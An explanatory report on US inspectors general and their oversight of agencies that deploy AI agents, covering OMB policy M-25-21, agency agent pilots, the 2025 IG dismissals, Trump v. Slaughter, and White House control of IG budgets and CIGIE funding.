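# Independent Internal Oversight of Government Agencies That Use AI Agents

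## What an inspector general is, and how agencies use AI agents

An inspector general (IG) is an official placed by law inside a government agency to audit and investigate it. The IG reports to both the head of the agency and the legislature, and looks for waste, fraud and abuse, for example a contractor who bills twice or a manager who hides a backlog. Much of an IG's work is checking how the agency makes decisions, such as who gets a benefit or whose tax return to review. Agencies have begun to hand parts of those decisions to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over several steps and can take actions like opening a file, sending a notice or closing a case.

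### Why Congress created inspectors general

Before Congress created IGs, some US agencies had internal audit and investigative units, but those units answered to the agency's own managers. An auditor who found a wasteful program might have to report it to the person who ran it. According to the Congressional Research Service primer *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), the State Department got an "IG and Comptroller" in 1959 and the Agriculture Department got an IG in 1962. The model that lasted came from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where congressional investigators had found widespread mismanagement and weak audit units. A House committee proposed putting a single official in charge of all the department's audits and investigations. That official would report directly to the secretary and have "no program operating responsibilities". Congress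 wrote this into law for the department in 1976, then extended the idea across government with the Inspector General Act of 1978, which began with 12 IGs. The Senate committee behind the Act wanted to end what it called the "inherent conflict of interest" of auditors who work for the person they audit.

The Act gives the IG a place inside the agency, direct access to its records, and the power to subpoena documents and hire staff. The agency head cannot stop an audit or an investigation, except in some national security cases. In return, the IG does not run programs or give orders. An IG who discovers that a benefits office has miscalculated thousands of debts can recommend a fix and publish a report, but cannot cancel any of the debts. The IG's power is limited in this way because an IG who could order changes would soon be auditing the results of those orders.

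IGs cannot give orders, but the Act requires them to keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed". Twice a year, the IG gives the agency head a report, which the head must send to Congress within 30 days. The head may add comments but cannot change the text. For reports of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, the deadline is seven days.

IGs do three kinds of review. An audit examines how a program as a whole performs and must meet the strictest standards of evidence and documentation. An inspection, also called an evaluation, is narrower, often covering one office or one aspect of a program, and its standards are less strict. An investigation pursues suspected misconduct by a particular employee, contractor or grantee and can lead to prosecution or dismissal. The IG for the Department of Veterans Affairs has used all three to examine veterans' waiting times: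 an audit across a regional network, an inspection of one medical facility, and an investigation of employees who had allegedly manipulated the figures. IGs will probably examine AI agents' mistakes mostly through audits and inspections, since an investigation needs a person to suspect.

As of August 2026 the United States had 70 IGs with a basis in statute, by the Congressional Research Service's count:

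- 33 "establishment" IGs cover cabinet departments and larger agencies. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them.
- 30 IGs cover "designated federal entities", mostly smaller boards and commissions, whose heads appoint them.
- 7 work under statutes of their own, five of them in the legislative branch and two in intelligence.

Whoever appoints an IG can generally also dismiss one. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. Most IGs cover a single agency, though the Treasury has a separate IG for tax administration, who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

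Three other kinds of watchdog often come up alongside IGs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress from outside the executive branch. It can compare many agencies at once, as it did in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report to members of Congress on how agencies buy AI. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which Congress set up in 2008, trains IG staff, organizes reviews in which IG offices check each other's work, and handles complaints against IGs themselves. An ombudsman takes complaints from individuals about an agency and tries to resolve their cases. The National Taxpayer Advocate does this inside the IRS.

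### A rule, a score and an agent

"Automated decision" covers several different things, and a watchdog has to look in a different place for each. Dana, an imaginary claimant, works part-time and receives a benefit of $1,200 a month. She loses the benefit for any month in which she earns more than $1,500, and earnings count in the month when she did the work. Her employer's payroll file shows $1,900 for March. But $500 of that was late pay for January, a slow month, so she stayed under the limit in both months and owes nothing.

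**A fixed rule** is an instruction that people wrote in advance. Here the rule might be to reclaim a month's benefit if the payroll figure for that month exceeds the limit. The computer compares $1,900 with $1,500 and mails Dana a demand for $1,200. Nobody has judged her case. An official decided once, perhaps years ago, to treat the month of payment as the month of work. An auditor can find this mistake by reading the rule, and can then be fairly sure that everyone with late pay has the same problem.

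**A risk score** is a number from a statistical model that ranks people or cases for attention but takes no action itself. A model built on past overpayments scores Dana 91 out of 100, putting her near the top of a caseworker's queue. The caseworker asks for payslips, sees the late pay and drops the matter. The caseworker made the decision about the debt, but no person chose to question Dana rather than a claimant with a score of 20. To check the ranking, the auditor needs to know who gets high scores and whether those people owe money more often than other claimants.

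The agency assigns an **AI agent** to resolve the mismatch. The agent is typically built around a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and has access to the agency's files and mail. It opens Dana's record, writes to her for an explanation, reads and summarizes her reply, works out the debt, and either passes the case to a caseworker or sends the demand itself. Suppose Dana attached a blurry photo of her payslip, and the agent wrote in its summary that she disputed the figure but gave no evidence. If the agent then sends the demand, no human has decided anything in the case. If a caseworker approves it first, a human decision is on record, but the caseworker has a long queue and a tidy summary, and may never open the photo. The outcome depended on whether the photo counted as evidence, and the agent had already decided that when it wrote the summary.

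To find this error, the auditor needs an action log, a time-stamped record of what the agent received, did and changed in Dana's case. Reading the rules won't reveal the error, because the rules may be correct, and an average accuracy rate won't reveal it if the agent reads most photos well. Errors are even harder to find when the agent wrongly closes a case, such as one where the agency owed the claimant money, because no letter goes out and nobody knows to complain.

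The value of having a caseworker at the end of the process depends on staffing. Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026) that an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. The remark doesn't show that the department has removed people from any particular decision. Veterans Affairs officials have promised that AI will not replace human claims processors. But according to Robles (2026), in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that some of the department's employees report incorrect information from its claims technology. If those employees are right, keeping human processors protects veterans only to the extent that the processors have time to catch the errors.

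### What federal policy requires

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued the main federal policy on agencies' use of AI, a memorandum titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) and usually called M-25-21. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Having a person check the output does not by itself take a system out of this category. The budget office presumes that many uses are high-impact, including determining whether someone stays eligible for a benefit, detecting fraud against public services, identifying criminal suspects and assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter the country.

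For high-impact AI an agency must do seven things:

- test the system before deployment;
- write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system has to review;
- monitor the system for harm once it is running;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
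- take feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had a year to comply. After that they have to stop any high-impact use that falls short.

These requirements would be demanding if they were harder to avoid. Systems that follow only human-written rules do not count as AI, so the requirements do not cover the fixed rule that billed Dana, even though it was the most automatic of the three. An official can also determine in writing that an AI output is not a "principal basis" for a decision, and might argue this about an agent on the grounds that it only summarizes. Each agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement that would raise overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. Agencies must publish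 summaries of their determinations and waivers, which a watchdog can use as a starting point. But the memorandum gives inspectors general no role in this process. The officials who make these decisions all work for the agency that wants to use the system, which is uncomfortably close to the arrangement Congress set out to end in 1978.

M-25-21 still appears to be in force as of early December 2026, although no official statement confirms it. A later memorandum from the budget office, which Government Executive covered in December 2025, addresses ideological bias in language models and adds separate contract requirements. Agencies also acted as if M-25-21 still applied. FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, reported that several agencies changed their public AI inventories around the April 2026 compliance deadline, and that some removed the high-impact label from certain uses. *OPM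 memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that in August the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, which requires extra scrutiny. M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, so whether these tools need the extra scrutiny seems to depend largely on what "supports" means.

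Agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, and had deployed or piloted about half of them (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*). They labeled 445 as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs (Government Executive, 2026). The inventories have gaps, so these figures are best read as minimums.

Agents also strain the way public bodies approve technology. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* and found that compliance units get involved at set moments, such as a new project or a new kind of data, and seldom after approval. An agent produces far too many events for such occasional review. The paper concludes that much of the daily oversight has to move to the staff who work alongside the agent, with some central control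 on top. Six interviews in one country, with people recruited through a course that Schmitz coordinated, can't settle the matter, but the conclusion fits M-25-21 reasonably well, since five of its seven practices continue after launch and the agency's own staff have to carry them out. An IG still has a role, because staff who share a workload with an agent are well placed to notice its mistakes but not to report that the whole arrangement was a bad idea.

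### Agents in US agencies in 2026

The clearest example is a pilot at the IRS. Machine-learning models already flag unusual tax returns, and the agency compares the flagged returns with other data to judge the risk of fraud or identity theft. The new agent would then review the taxpayer's response, summarize it, build the case and hand it to an employee "at the point where it's really ready to make a decision", according to Jim Clifford, the IRS official in charge of this work, in FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026). Clifford describes the agent's share as "clerical, rote work" and says that people will still make the judgments. There was no deployment date as of November 2026. Dana's payslip is a reason to be wary of the word "clerical", because her case went wrong during the same kind of work, reading what a person sent and summarizing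 it for someone else.

FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reports that the IRS had two other agents awaiting deployment in early 2026. One would route scanned mail from taxpayers. The other, which the Treasury labels high-impact, would check the code that runs the agency's cloud systems and could make "bounded decisions", with a human accountable at every level.

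The Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, already uses an AI agent to answer questions from the public. The agent responds to 100,000 traveler conversations a month and has resolved 96% of inquiries without passing them to a person (Robles, 2026, *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month*). The 96% figure comes from Salesforce, the software company. It measures how rarely a human stepped in, so an inquiry could well count as resolved even if the traveler got a wrong answer and gave up.

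None of these agents decides a benefit or a penalty alone. The Social Security Administration has automated whole decisions, but apparently not with an agent. Its Straight Through Processing system has taken more than 340,000 claims for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, from application through adjudication, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization*, which treats the system as separate from the agency's agentic AI. If the system runs purely on written rules, M-25-21 does not apply to it. How concerning that is depends largely on how many of the 340,000 claims were refused, because a quick approval rarely harms the applicant.

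## Appointing, removing and replacing the watchdog

An IG who examines an agency's AI agent may embarrass the people who bought it. Whether an IG will take that risk depends partly on who appointed them and who can remove them. In the United States, the rules on appointing and removing IGs have been under heavy strain since January 2025.

### Who appoints an IG and who can dismiss one

By law, whoever appoints an inspector general (IG) must choose "without regard to political affiliation" and on the basis of integrity and ability in a field such as accounting, auditing, law or investigations. The law's list of fields does not include computing or statistics. CIGIE, the IGs' coordinating council, recommends candidates, but the appointer decides. The Senate confirms half of all IGs, and agency heads appoint the other half, according to the Congressional Research Service.

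Senate confirmation seems to make an inspector general (IG) more independent than appointment by the agency head, who would be choosing their own auditor. Gary Kepplinger, as GAO's general counsel, argued that an IG is more independent the further the appointer is from the agency. Critics say that a Senate vote makes the job more political and that confirmation takes so long that offices go without a permanent head.

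The Postal Service's IG has the strongest protection against dismissal. Seven of the nine postal governors and three members of the Postal Regulatory Commission must agree in writing to dismiss the IG, and only "for cause", meaning a fault such as malfeasance or neglect of duty. At smaller agencies run by a board, two-thirds of the members must agree. The president can dismiss a Senate-confirmed IG for any reason, without anyone else's agreement.

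A 2008 law required the president to notify Congress before dismissing an inspector general (IG), and a 2022 law made the notice more demanding. The president must now write to both houses 30 days before the dismissal, give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", and disclose any inquiry into the IG. The 2022 law also limits when an IG can be put on leave. Congress has a month to ask whether the IG is being dismissed to protect someone from an investigation, but it has no power to stop the dismissal.

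### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, the White House personnel office sent a group of IGs a two-sentence email dismissing them because of "changing priorities". The agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Congress had received no notice. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 dismissals, and Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* counts 17. President Trump told reporters, "I don't know them, but some people thought that some were unfair", and a White House statement called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

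Eight of the IGs, including those for Defense, Veterans Affairs and Labor, sued in February. They asked the court to declare the dismissals legally ineffective, to stop their agencies from obstructing them, and to award back pay. On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law but refused to reinstate them.

The judge refused to reinstate the IGs because she found no irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot make good later. A court will usually order this kind of remedy only to prevent such harm. The law had entitled the IGs to 30 days' notice, so the judge reasoned that they had lost 30 days in office. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm". Reinstatement would also have achieved little, because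 Trump could have sent Congress a proper notice and dismissed them all again a month later, and they might have spent that month on leave.

This is largely the fault of the statute's design. Congress protected IGs by requiring a delay before removal, and the court measured the harm by the length of that delay. If the IGs eventually win, the government might owe each of them about a month's pay, which is a small penalty for ignoring the rule. The missing notice arguably did more harm to members of Congress, who lost their chance to ask why the IGs were being removed. Some senators filed a brief supporting the IGs, but they were not plaintiffs.

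The case was still open in late July 2026, when the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* ends. Reyes had paused it until the Supreme Court ruled on a related dismissal. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for motions for summary judgment, meaning a decision without a trial, and to arrange a conference for late August. She had treated the IGs' original motion as a request for a permanent injunction, so reinstatement is probably no longer available. The remaining remedies are back pay and perhaps a formal declaration that the dismissals were unlawful. She has not decided whether Congress can require the notice.

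### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves

The related case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates business practices. A statute allowed the president to remove its commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any of these. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the statute was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president and that officials who use this power act on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to remove them at will. The ruling overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed the commissioners' protection on the grounds that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

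Most IGs had never had for-cause protection, though some reformers had wanted it for them for years. That day, they lost much of the prospect of getting it. Whether Congress could still grant it by law depends on whether an IG exercises executive power and what kind of officer an IG is.

IGs can reasonably argue that they don't exercise executive power, because they write no regulations and give no orders. The Court declined to define the limits of executive power, and it cited an older case that had set apart powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress do its own work. Audits fit that description. But elsewhere the opinion lists investigative powers among the "quintessentially executive" ones, and it holds that everyone within the president's "general administrative control" must be removable at will. An IG sits inside a department, reports to its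 head and can subpoena a contractor, so a law that let the president remove Senate-confirmed IGs only for cause would probably be struck down.

The second issue is whether an IG is an "inferior officer", meaning one who works under a superior other than the president. A 2025 article in the legal affairs publication Lawfare concluded that an IG probably is. This matters because the Supreme Court held in the 19th-century case *United States v. Perkins* that Congress may restrict the removal of inferior officers when it has authorized department heads to appoint them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that *Slaughter* did not settle how much of that rule survives.

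IGs appointed by agency heads may now have a better claim to for-cause protection than Senate-confirmed IGs, even though they are usually considered less independent. But the existing protection for agency-appointed IGs, the two-thirds board vote, has weakened, because a president who can dismiss board members at will can change who votes.

Courts are working through the issue in cases about immigration judges and other federal employees:

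- In June 2026 a full federal appeals court agreed to review a decision that the attorney general can fire "inferior officers" without restriction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026).
- In October, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge*, District Judge Jesse Furman rejected the argument that civil service law usurps presidential power. Accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system", Furman wrote.
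- In early December another challenge by a dismissed immigration judge was allowed to go ahead (Wagner (2026), in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

IGs' employees also have a stake in these cases. The auditors who draft the reports are mostly civil servants, and if they lose their job protections, a president could fire the auditor who wrote an embarrassing finding without removing the IG.

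The 30-day notice is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than a for-cause rule, because it leaves the decision entirely with the president, but it could still be struck down. Government lawyers have argued that it is unconstitutional, and the 2025 Lawfare article said they had "a pretty strong argument". *Slaughter* gives them another, since the majority wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a president with "those with whom he cannot work". If the delay is the problem, Congress could remove it and still require the president to give reasons. The statutes for IGs in the legislative branch already do roughly this, requiring a written explanation but no advance notice.

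On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court ruled for a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, whom Trump had tried to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service describes the ruling as upholding the governors' for-cause protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports a narrower ruling, that the administration had failed to let her argue her case. Neither reading helps IGs much. The modern IG dates from the 1970s, and the closest early equivalent in the *Slaughter* opinion is the Comptroller of the Treasury, who checked government accounts. In 1789, James Madison proposed that the Comptroller serve for a term of years "unless sooner removed by the President".

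### The argument for presidential control

The case for letting presidents dismiss IGs at will is stronger than the events of January 2025 suggest. IGs can subpoena documents, some of their offices have law enforcement powers, and they are unelected. Soskin (2025), a former IG for the Department of Transportation, told Reyes's court in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* that at-will removal is "the overwhelming default rule" and that the exceptions do not cover IGs. America First Legal, a group behind the brief, added that ruling for the dismissed IGs would make executive officials less accountable.

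The majority in *Slaughter* developed the point about accountability, arguing that voters know whom to blame when one person is in charge. It added that an official whom the president cannot remove is still exposed to politics and tends to become more dependent on Congress. A for-cause rule also has a practical problem, because it is designed for misconduct and an IG can be bad at the job without committing any. One who does not know how to audit an AI agent, and has no interest in learning, might do serious harm by leaving it unaudited.

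The reply is that voters can blame a president only for what they find out about. *Slaughter* quotes Alexander Hamilton's view that a single executive helps the people in "discovering with facility and clearness the misconduct of the persons they trust". IG reports are one way voters discover that misconduct. A president who dismisses the person who would have reported a failure becomes harder to hold responsible for it. Requiring a president to give reasons for dismissing an IG therefore increases accountability. Voters can't tell from two sentences about priorities whether any particular IG was lazy, biased or good at the job.

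This reply seems right as a defense of requiring written reasons for removing an inspector general. It is a weaker defense of allowing removal only for cause, because it doesn't adequately address the problem of an inspector general who is merely useless.

### What a replacement can do

For years after an inspector general's (IG's) dismissal has left the news, the replacement decides which audits begin, who leads them and what goes into the reports. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* describes how replacements have done this at several departments, based largely on accounts from 11 current and former employees of IG offices, most of them unnamed.

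Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the Veterans Affairs secretary, Doug Collins, before Trump made her the department's IG. Employees told NOTUS that Mason followed Collins's requests on the timing and focus of some reports, delayed reports on the department's electronic health records, and limited what her office published about staff shortages. Drafts that NOTUS obtained support the claim about staff shortages. They contained whole sections on how the loss of primary care doctors was affecting the health system, which the published report left out. Mason also stopped issuing early alerts about urgent problems. Her predecessors gave the veterans' committees in Congress a week's notice of reports and offered briefings on any that weren't routine. Mason confirmed that she briefs the committees only when a report comes out, and only if members ask.

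Mason says her office is still independent. She told NOTUS that she passes Collins's concerns to her staff but that she alone makes the final decision. She told staff that the material on doctors was outside the report's scope. She said medical staff who described shortages were giving their "perception", and that printing it would have been "hearsay". She also said "It's not about 'gotcha' with the department", and she was waiting for the department to set out its workforce goals before raising concerns about cuts.

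Some of this is fair, since an IG is entitled to overrule the staff and a report shouldn't treat a complaint as a proven fact. But auditors can ordinarily check hearsay, and a department can tell them how many doctors it employs. Waiting for the department to explain its goals is harder to defend, because it lets the office under review decide when the review can start.

The Labor Department's new IG is Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman. Two people told NOTUS that he fired the career official in charge of investigations almost immediately after taking office. That official had been leading an inquiry into alleged misconduct by then-Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer, who had served in Congress with D'Esposito. She has since left her post, and the inquiry's report had not come out when NOTUS published its story. D'Esposito also appeared with Trump at a campaign event and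 urged the audience to vote Republican. His office did not respond to NOTUS. A White House spokesperson described Trump's choices as "highly-qualified and accomplished individuals".

Brian Harrison, the acting IG at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, told a joint meeting with the department's staff that Congress had meant IGs to be "the strong right arm of the secretary", and that their independence was supposed to reduce friction. Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump dismissed as the Interior Department's IG, holds the opposite view and describes IGs as "the umpires calling balls and strikes".

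Harrison's view has some support in the law. The Inspector General Act makes IGs responsible for preventing fraud as well as detecting it, and for recommending better policies. An IG whom the secretary trusts might hear about a new AI agent while there is still time to change it, whereas one who acts as an umpire might not hear about it until thousands of letters have gone out.

The two views agree only when the wrongdoer is someone else. The secretary and the IG both want to stop a contractor from overbilling, but they may want different things when the secretary's own program is at fault, and the Act exists largely for those cases. For example, when the late pay of Dana, a claimant, was mistaken for a debt, the AI agent wrongly demanded $1,200 from her. That amount would have been added to the department's count of overpayments found, so during a campaign against fraud the agent's errors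 would look like successes. An IG who saw the office as the secretary's right arm could exclude the agent's handling of photographed payslips from the audit and publish everything else, leaving outsiders with no sign that anything was missing.

### Vacancies and acting IGs

A president can also leave the post empty. The State Department, the Environmental Protection Agency and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) all lost their IGs early in Trump's second term, and NOTUS found that none yet had a Senate-confirmed successor. USAID's IG, Paul Martin, lost his job a day after his office published warnings about the effects of dismantling the agency. The Congressional Research Service says vacancies across government stayed high in 2025 and 2026, partly because of the pace of nominations and Senate action on them.

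When a Senate-confirmed IG leaves, the deputy the IG named in advance as "first assistant" takes over automatically. The president can choose someone else after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but that person must have worked in an IG office for at least 90 of the 365 days before the vacancy.

CIGIE once told Senate leaders that an acting IG, however able, has less authority to set new policies and will inevitably look less independent. An acting IG who wants the permanent job also has a reason not to annoy the people who fill it. But some IGs and IG staff who answered a GAO survey said acting IGs are no less independent, since they have the same legal powers and are usually career employees who care about independence. This is evidence of what people inside the system believe, and some of them had an interest in the answer.

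A career official serving as acting IG can act independently and still be replaced, as happened at the Education Department. René Rocque, its acting IG, complained to Congress of "unreasonable denials and delays" while she was examining staff cuts at the department, and Trump replaced her soon afterward. Government Executive reported that Trump had replaced the acting heads of three IG offices by September 2025, which the law allows if the new person comes from an IG office. The timing at Education doesn't prove a motive, but other acting IGs very likely noticed it.

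The best available figures on output come from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan nonprofit. It compared the IG offices of cabinet departments in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year with the same months in each year from 2020 to 2024. On average, they issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports. Several things changed at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of vacancies or of new IGs. The offices had also lost nearly 20% of their staff on average. If that figure has a similar baseline, each remaining employee produced slightly more audits, and staff losses alone could account for the fall. The figures also don't measure what the reports contain, so the report on doctors at Veterans Affairs would count the same with or without its missing sections.

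A more informative study would follow the same offices through changes of leadership, compare them with offices that kept their inspector general, and look at how drafts changed before publication.

### Options that remain

| Option | For federal IGs after *Slaughter* | For states and other countries |
|---|---|---|
| For-cause protection | Probably invalid for Senate-confirmed IGs, unsettled for those whom agency heads appoint | Available if the local constitution allows it |
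| Notice with written reasons | In dispute; reasons without a delay look safer | Useful if someone can enforce it |
| Fixed term | Valid, but the president can end it early | Strong when paired with for-cause protection |
| Qualification rules | Probably valid if they leave a real choice | Easy to adopt |
| Limits on who may act | Probably valid | Needed wherever appointments are slow |
| Appointment by the legislature | Valid for a body that assists Congress and does not enforce the law | Probably the strongest, with cross-party consent |

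Only two of the 70 IGs serve fixed terms, seven years at the Postal Service and five at the Capitol Police. *Slaughter* accepts terms so long as the president can remove the official before the end. A term can still offer some protection under that rule. Under Madison's plan for the Comptroller, the official would depend both on the president, who could remove him, and on the Senate, which would have to consent to every reappointment. A term also gives a new president a normal way to bring in new people without a mass dismissal. It should probably not be renewable, because an IG who hopes for a second term has a reason to go easy in the last year of the first.

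Qualification rules would have made more difference to the cases above. A ban on appointing anyone who had recently worked for the department's leadership would have kept Mason from the Veterans Affairs post. D'Esposito came from Congress, so excluding him would have required a separate rule against appointing people who had recently held partisan office. Congress could also add data analysis or computing to the list of qualifying skills. *Slaughter* is about removal and does not call such rules into question, although a challenger could quote its language about presidents choosing their own assistants.

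The 90-day rule for acting inspectors general (IGs) keeps outsiders out of the job, but a president can still search every IG office in the government for someone agreeable. A stricter law would let only the first assistant become acting IG. The outgoing IG would then have chosen the successor before anyone knew which investigation would matter. A bad IG could choose a bad successor, so the law would work best with a deadline for nominating a permanent IG.

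The rule on acting IGs also limits the Senate's power over appointments. *Slaughter* leaves senators free to reject any nominee, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require confirmation for more inferior officers. But rejecting a nominee leaves a vacancy, which current law lets the president fill with an acting IG of his choice. The Senate has not readily rejected nominees either. It confirmed Mason despite Democrats' criticism of her earlier job with Collins.

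Appointment by the legislature avoids the removal problem. The Supreme Court wrote that if Congress wants independent agencies "to assist it with its functions, it may do so". GAO already audits from outside the executive branch, and Congress could create a similar auditor for government AI, whose head no president could dismiss. This auditor could investigate and publish, but it could not enforce anything and would have to examine agencies from outside. It might also stay silent about problems whenever the president's party controlled Congress.

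States and other countries have more freedom, because *Slaughter* is based on Article II of the US Constitution, which governs only the federal executive. A state whose own constitution allows it could combine a single long term, for-cause protection and legislative appointment for its IG. In a parliamentary system, the party that runs the agencies usually also has a majority in parliament. A simple majority vote would let the government pick its own auditor, so both appointment and dismissal need the agreement of at least part of the opposition.

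## Control of the watchdog's budget and staff

An IG who keeps the job still needs an office of inspector general (OIG) with auditors, investigators and a budget. Many of the people who control an OIG's money work for the agency under review or for the president, and they can weaken the office at several points without dismissing anyone.

### From request to release

Suppose an IG wants an extra $2 million for a team to examine the AI agent that sent Dana her demand for $1,200. The IG includes the money in a budget request to the agency head, who runs the program the team would examine and may reduce the amount before forwarding the request. The White House budget office can also reduce it before the president sends a budget to Congress.

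The Inspector General Act makes these cuts visible by requiring the president's budget to show the IG's original request next to the president's own figure. The IG may add a comment if the lower amount would "substantially inhibit" the office's work. *Weakening the watchdogs*, Piper's analysis for the Partnership for Public Service, reports that the Transportation Department's OIG used those words about a proposed 13% cut for 2027. But the Act requires only a total, plus separate figures for training and for supporting CIGIE, so Congress might never learn that the missing $2 million was for an AI team. An IG who expects a refusal may also request less in the first place, in which case the budget would not show a cut.

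Congress then decides how much to appropriate. If Congress is late, a temporary law usually continues funding at about last year's level, and the new team has to wait.

Even after Congress has approved the OIG's money, the OIG can't spend it until the budget office releases it, a step known as apportionment. Apportionment is meant to stop agencies from running out of money before the year ends. An official who spends more than the budget office has released risks discipline and even prosecution, so an IG can't ignore a refusal to release money. According to Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which began a lawsuit over CIGIE's money, the budget office may hold money in reserve only for contingencies, for savings, or where another law specifically allows it. Congress deleted a vaguer ground, "other developments", in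 1974 so that presidents could not use it to block spending they disliked.

Since 2022 the budget office has had to publish its apportionments, but it took down the public database in March 2025. That July a federal judge, in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), held that the office must publish each apportionment within two days and told it to "stop violating the law!" The office posted thousands of apportionments but withheld some of the "spend plans" that their binding footnotes referred to. A judge later ordered it to disclose those too, according to *Court once again shuts down OMB attempts to keep spending secret* by CREW, one of the groups that sued.

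Protect Democracy, another of those groups, has counted the times the budget office used apportionment to hold back or redirect money. Its *Apportionment Abuses Scorecard* (2026) lists 167 apportionments in the past year that put money on "unallocated" lines, where an agency can't spend it, and 219 that used footnotes to enforce policy. The counts cover the whole government and don't show how many OIGs were affected. But a footnote could in principle limit Dana's IG to investigating fraud by claimants, and none of the $2 million could then be spent on scrutinizing the agent. A court has struck down one of the policy footnotes, so an IG might win a challenge, though probably not before the end of the fiscal year.

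### How the budget office closed CIGIE

On September 26, 2025, budget office staff told CIGIE, the IGs' coordinating council, of a "policy decision" to release none of the money in its fund for the fiscal year starting on October 1. The fund held at least $27 million. CIGIE should have been hard to defund, because most of its money comes from dues that OIGs pay out of their own appropriations, and each year's dues pay for the following year. The fund never expires, so a government shutdown should not affect it.

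The budget office had approved CIGIE's money for each of the four previous fiscal years before the year began, according to dates in OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund*, part of a website that republishes apportionments. Three of those approvals came up to 15 days after the September 10 deadline in the office's own guidance, but the money still arrived on time.

This time CIGIE had to close. *Trump faces GOP pushback over axing watchdog group* (Bogardus, 2025) reported that it planned to furlough 25 employees. Its training institute, which had enrolled more than 10,600 students in fiscal 2024, stopped work, and so did the committee that handles complaints against IGs. Oversight.gov, a public library of more than 30,000 OIG reports, went offline. Garcia and Raskin (2025), the senior Democrats on two House committees, listed 28 OIGs that relied on CIGIE's systems, including those for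 Veterans Affairs, Education and tax administration. Many lost their websites, and some also lost their hotlines.

A budget office spokesman said IGs had "become corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public". If that were true, closing CIGIE would be a poor remedy, because CIGIE runs one of the few formal processes for complaints against IGs. Budget office staff also told senators that the decision might be part of a review of CIGIE's work. Two Republican committee chairs, Collins and Grassley (2025), replied that the review could go ahead while CIGIE stayed open, and that any harm would be "solely due to OMB's decision".

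The budget office relented in stages. Within days it released $5 million for CIGIE's Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, which runs a data analytics platform that other OIGs use. CIGIE itself had to wait until November 18 for $4.287 million, which it could use only for salaries, expenses and legally required payments through January 30, 2026. By the fourth version of the apportionment on OpenOMB, the total for 2026 had reached about $14.4 million, plus $4.6 million for analytics. According to the complaint, CIGIE had usually received at least $18 million at the start of the year. It therefore got roughly a fifth less than usual, and it had no money approved for the last quarter until that fourth version.

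The fourth version also puts off $36.4 million until fiscal 2027. Much of that money is dues that CIGIE always meant to spend the following year, so the delay is less serious than it looks.

Three nonprofits sued in December 2025, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Office of Management and Budget* (2025) lists the case as ongoing. CIGIE seems to have reopened because of pressure from two senators of the president's party, who had sponsored the law that created it. That protection is fragile. American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) reports that a House committee has since advanced a bill to abolish CIGIE.

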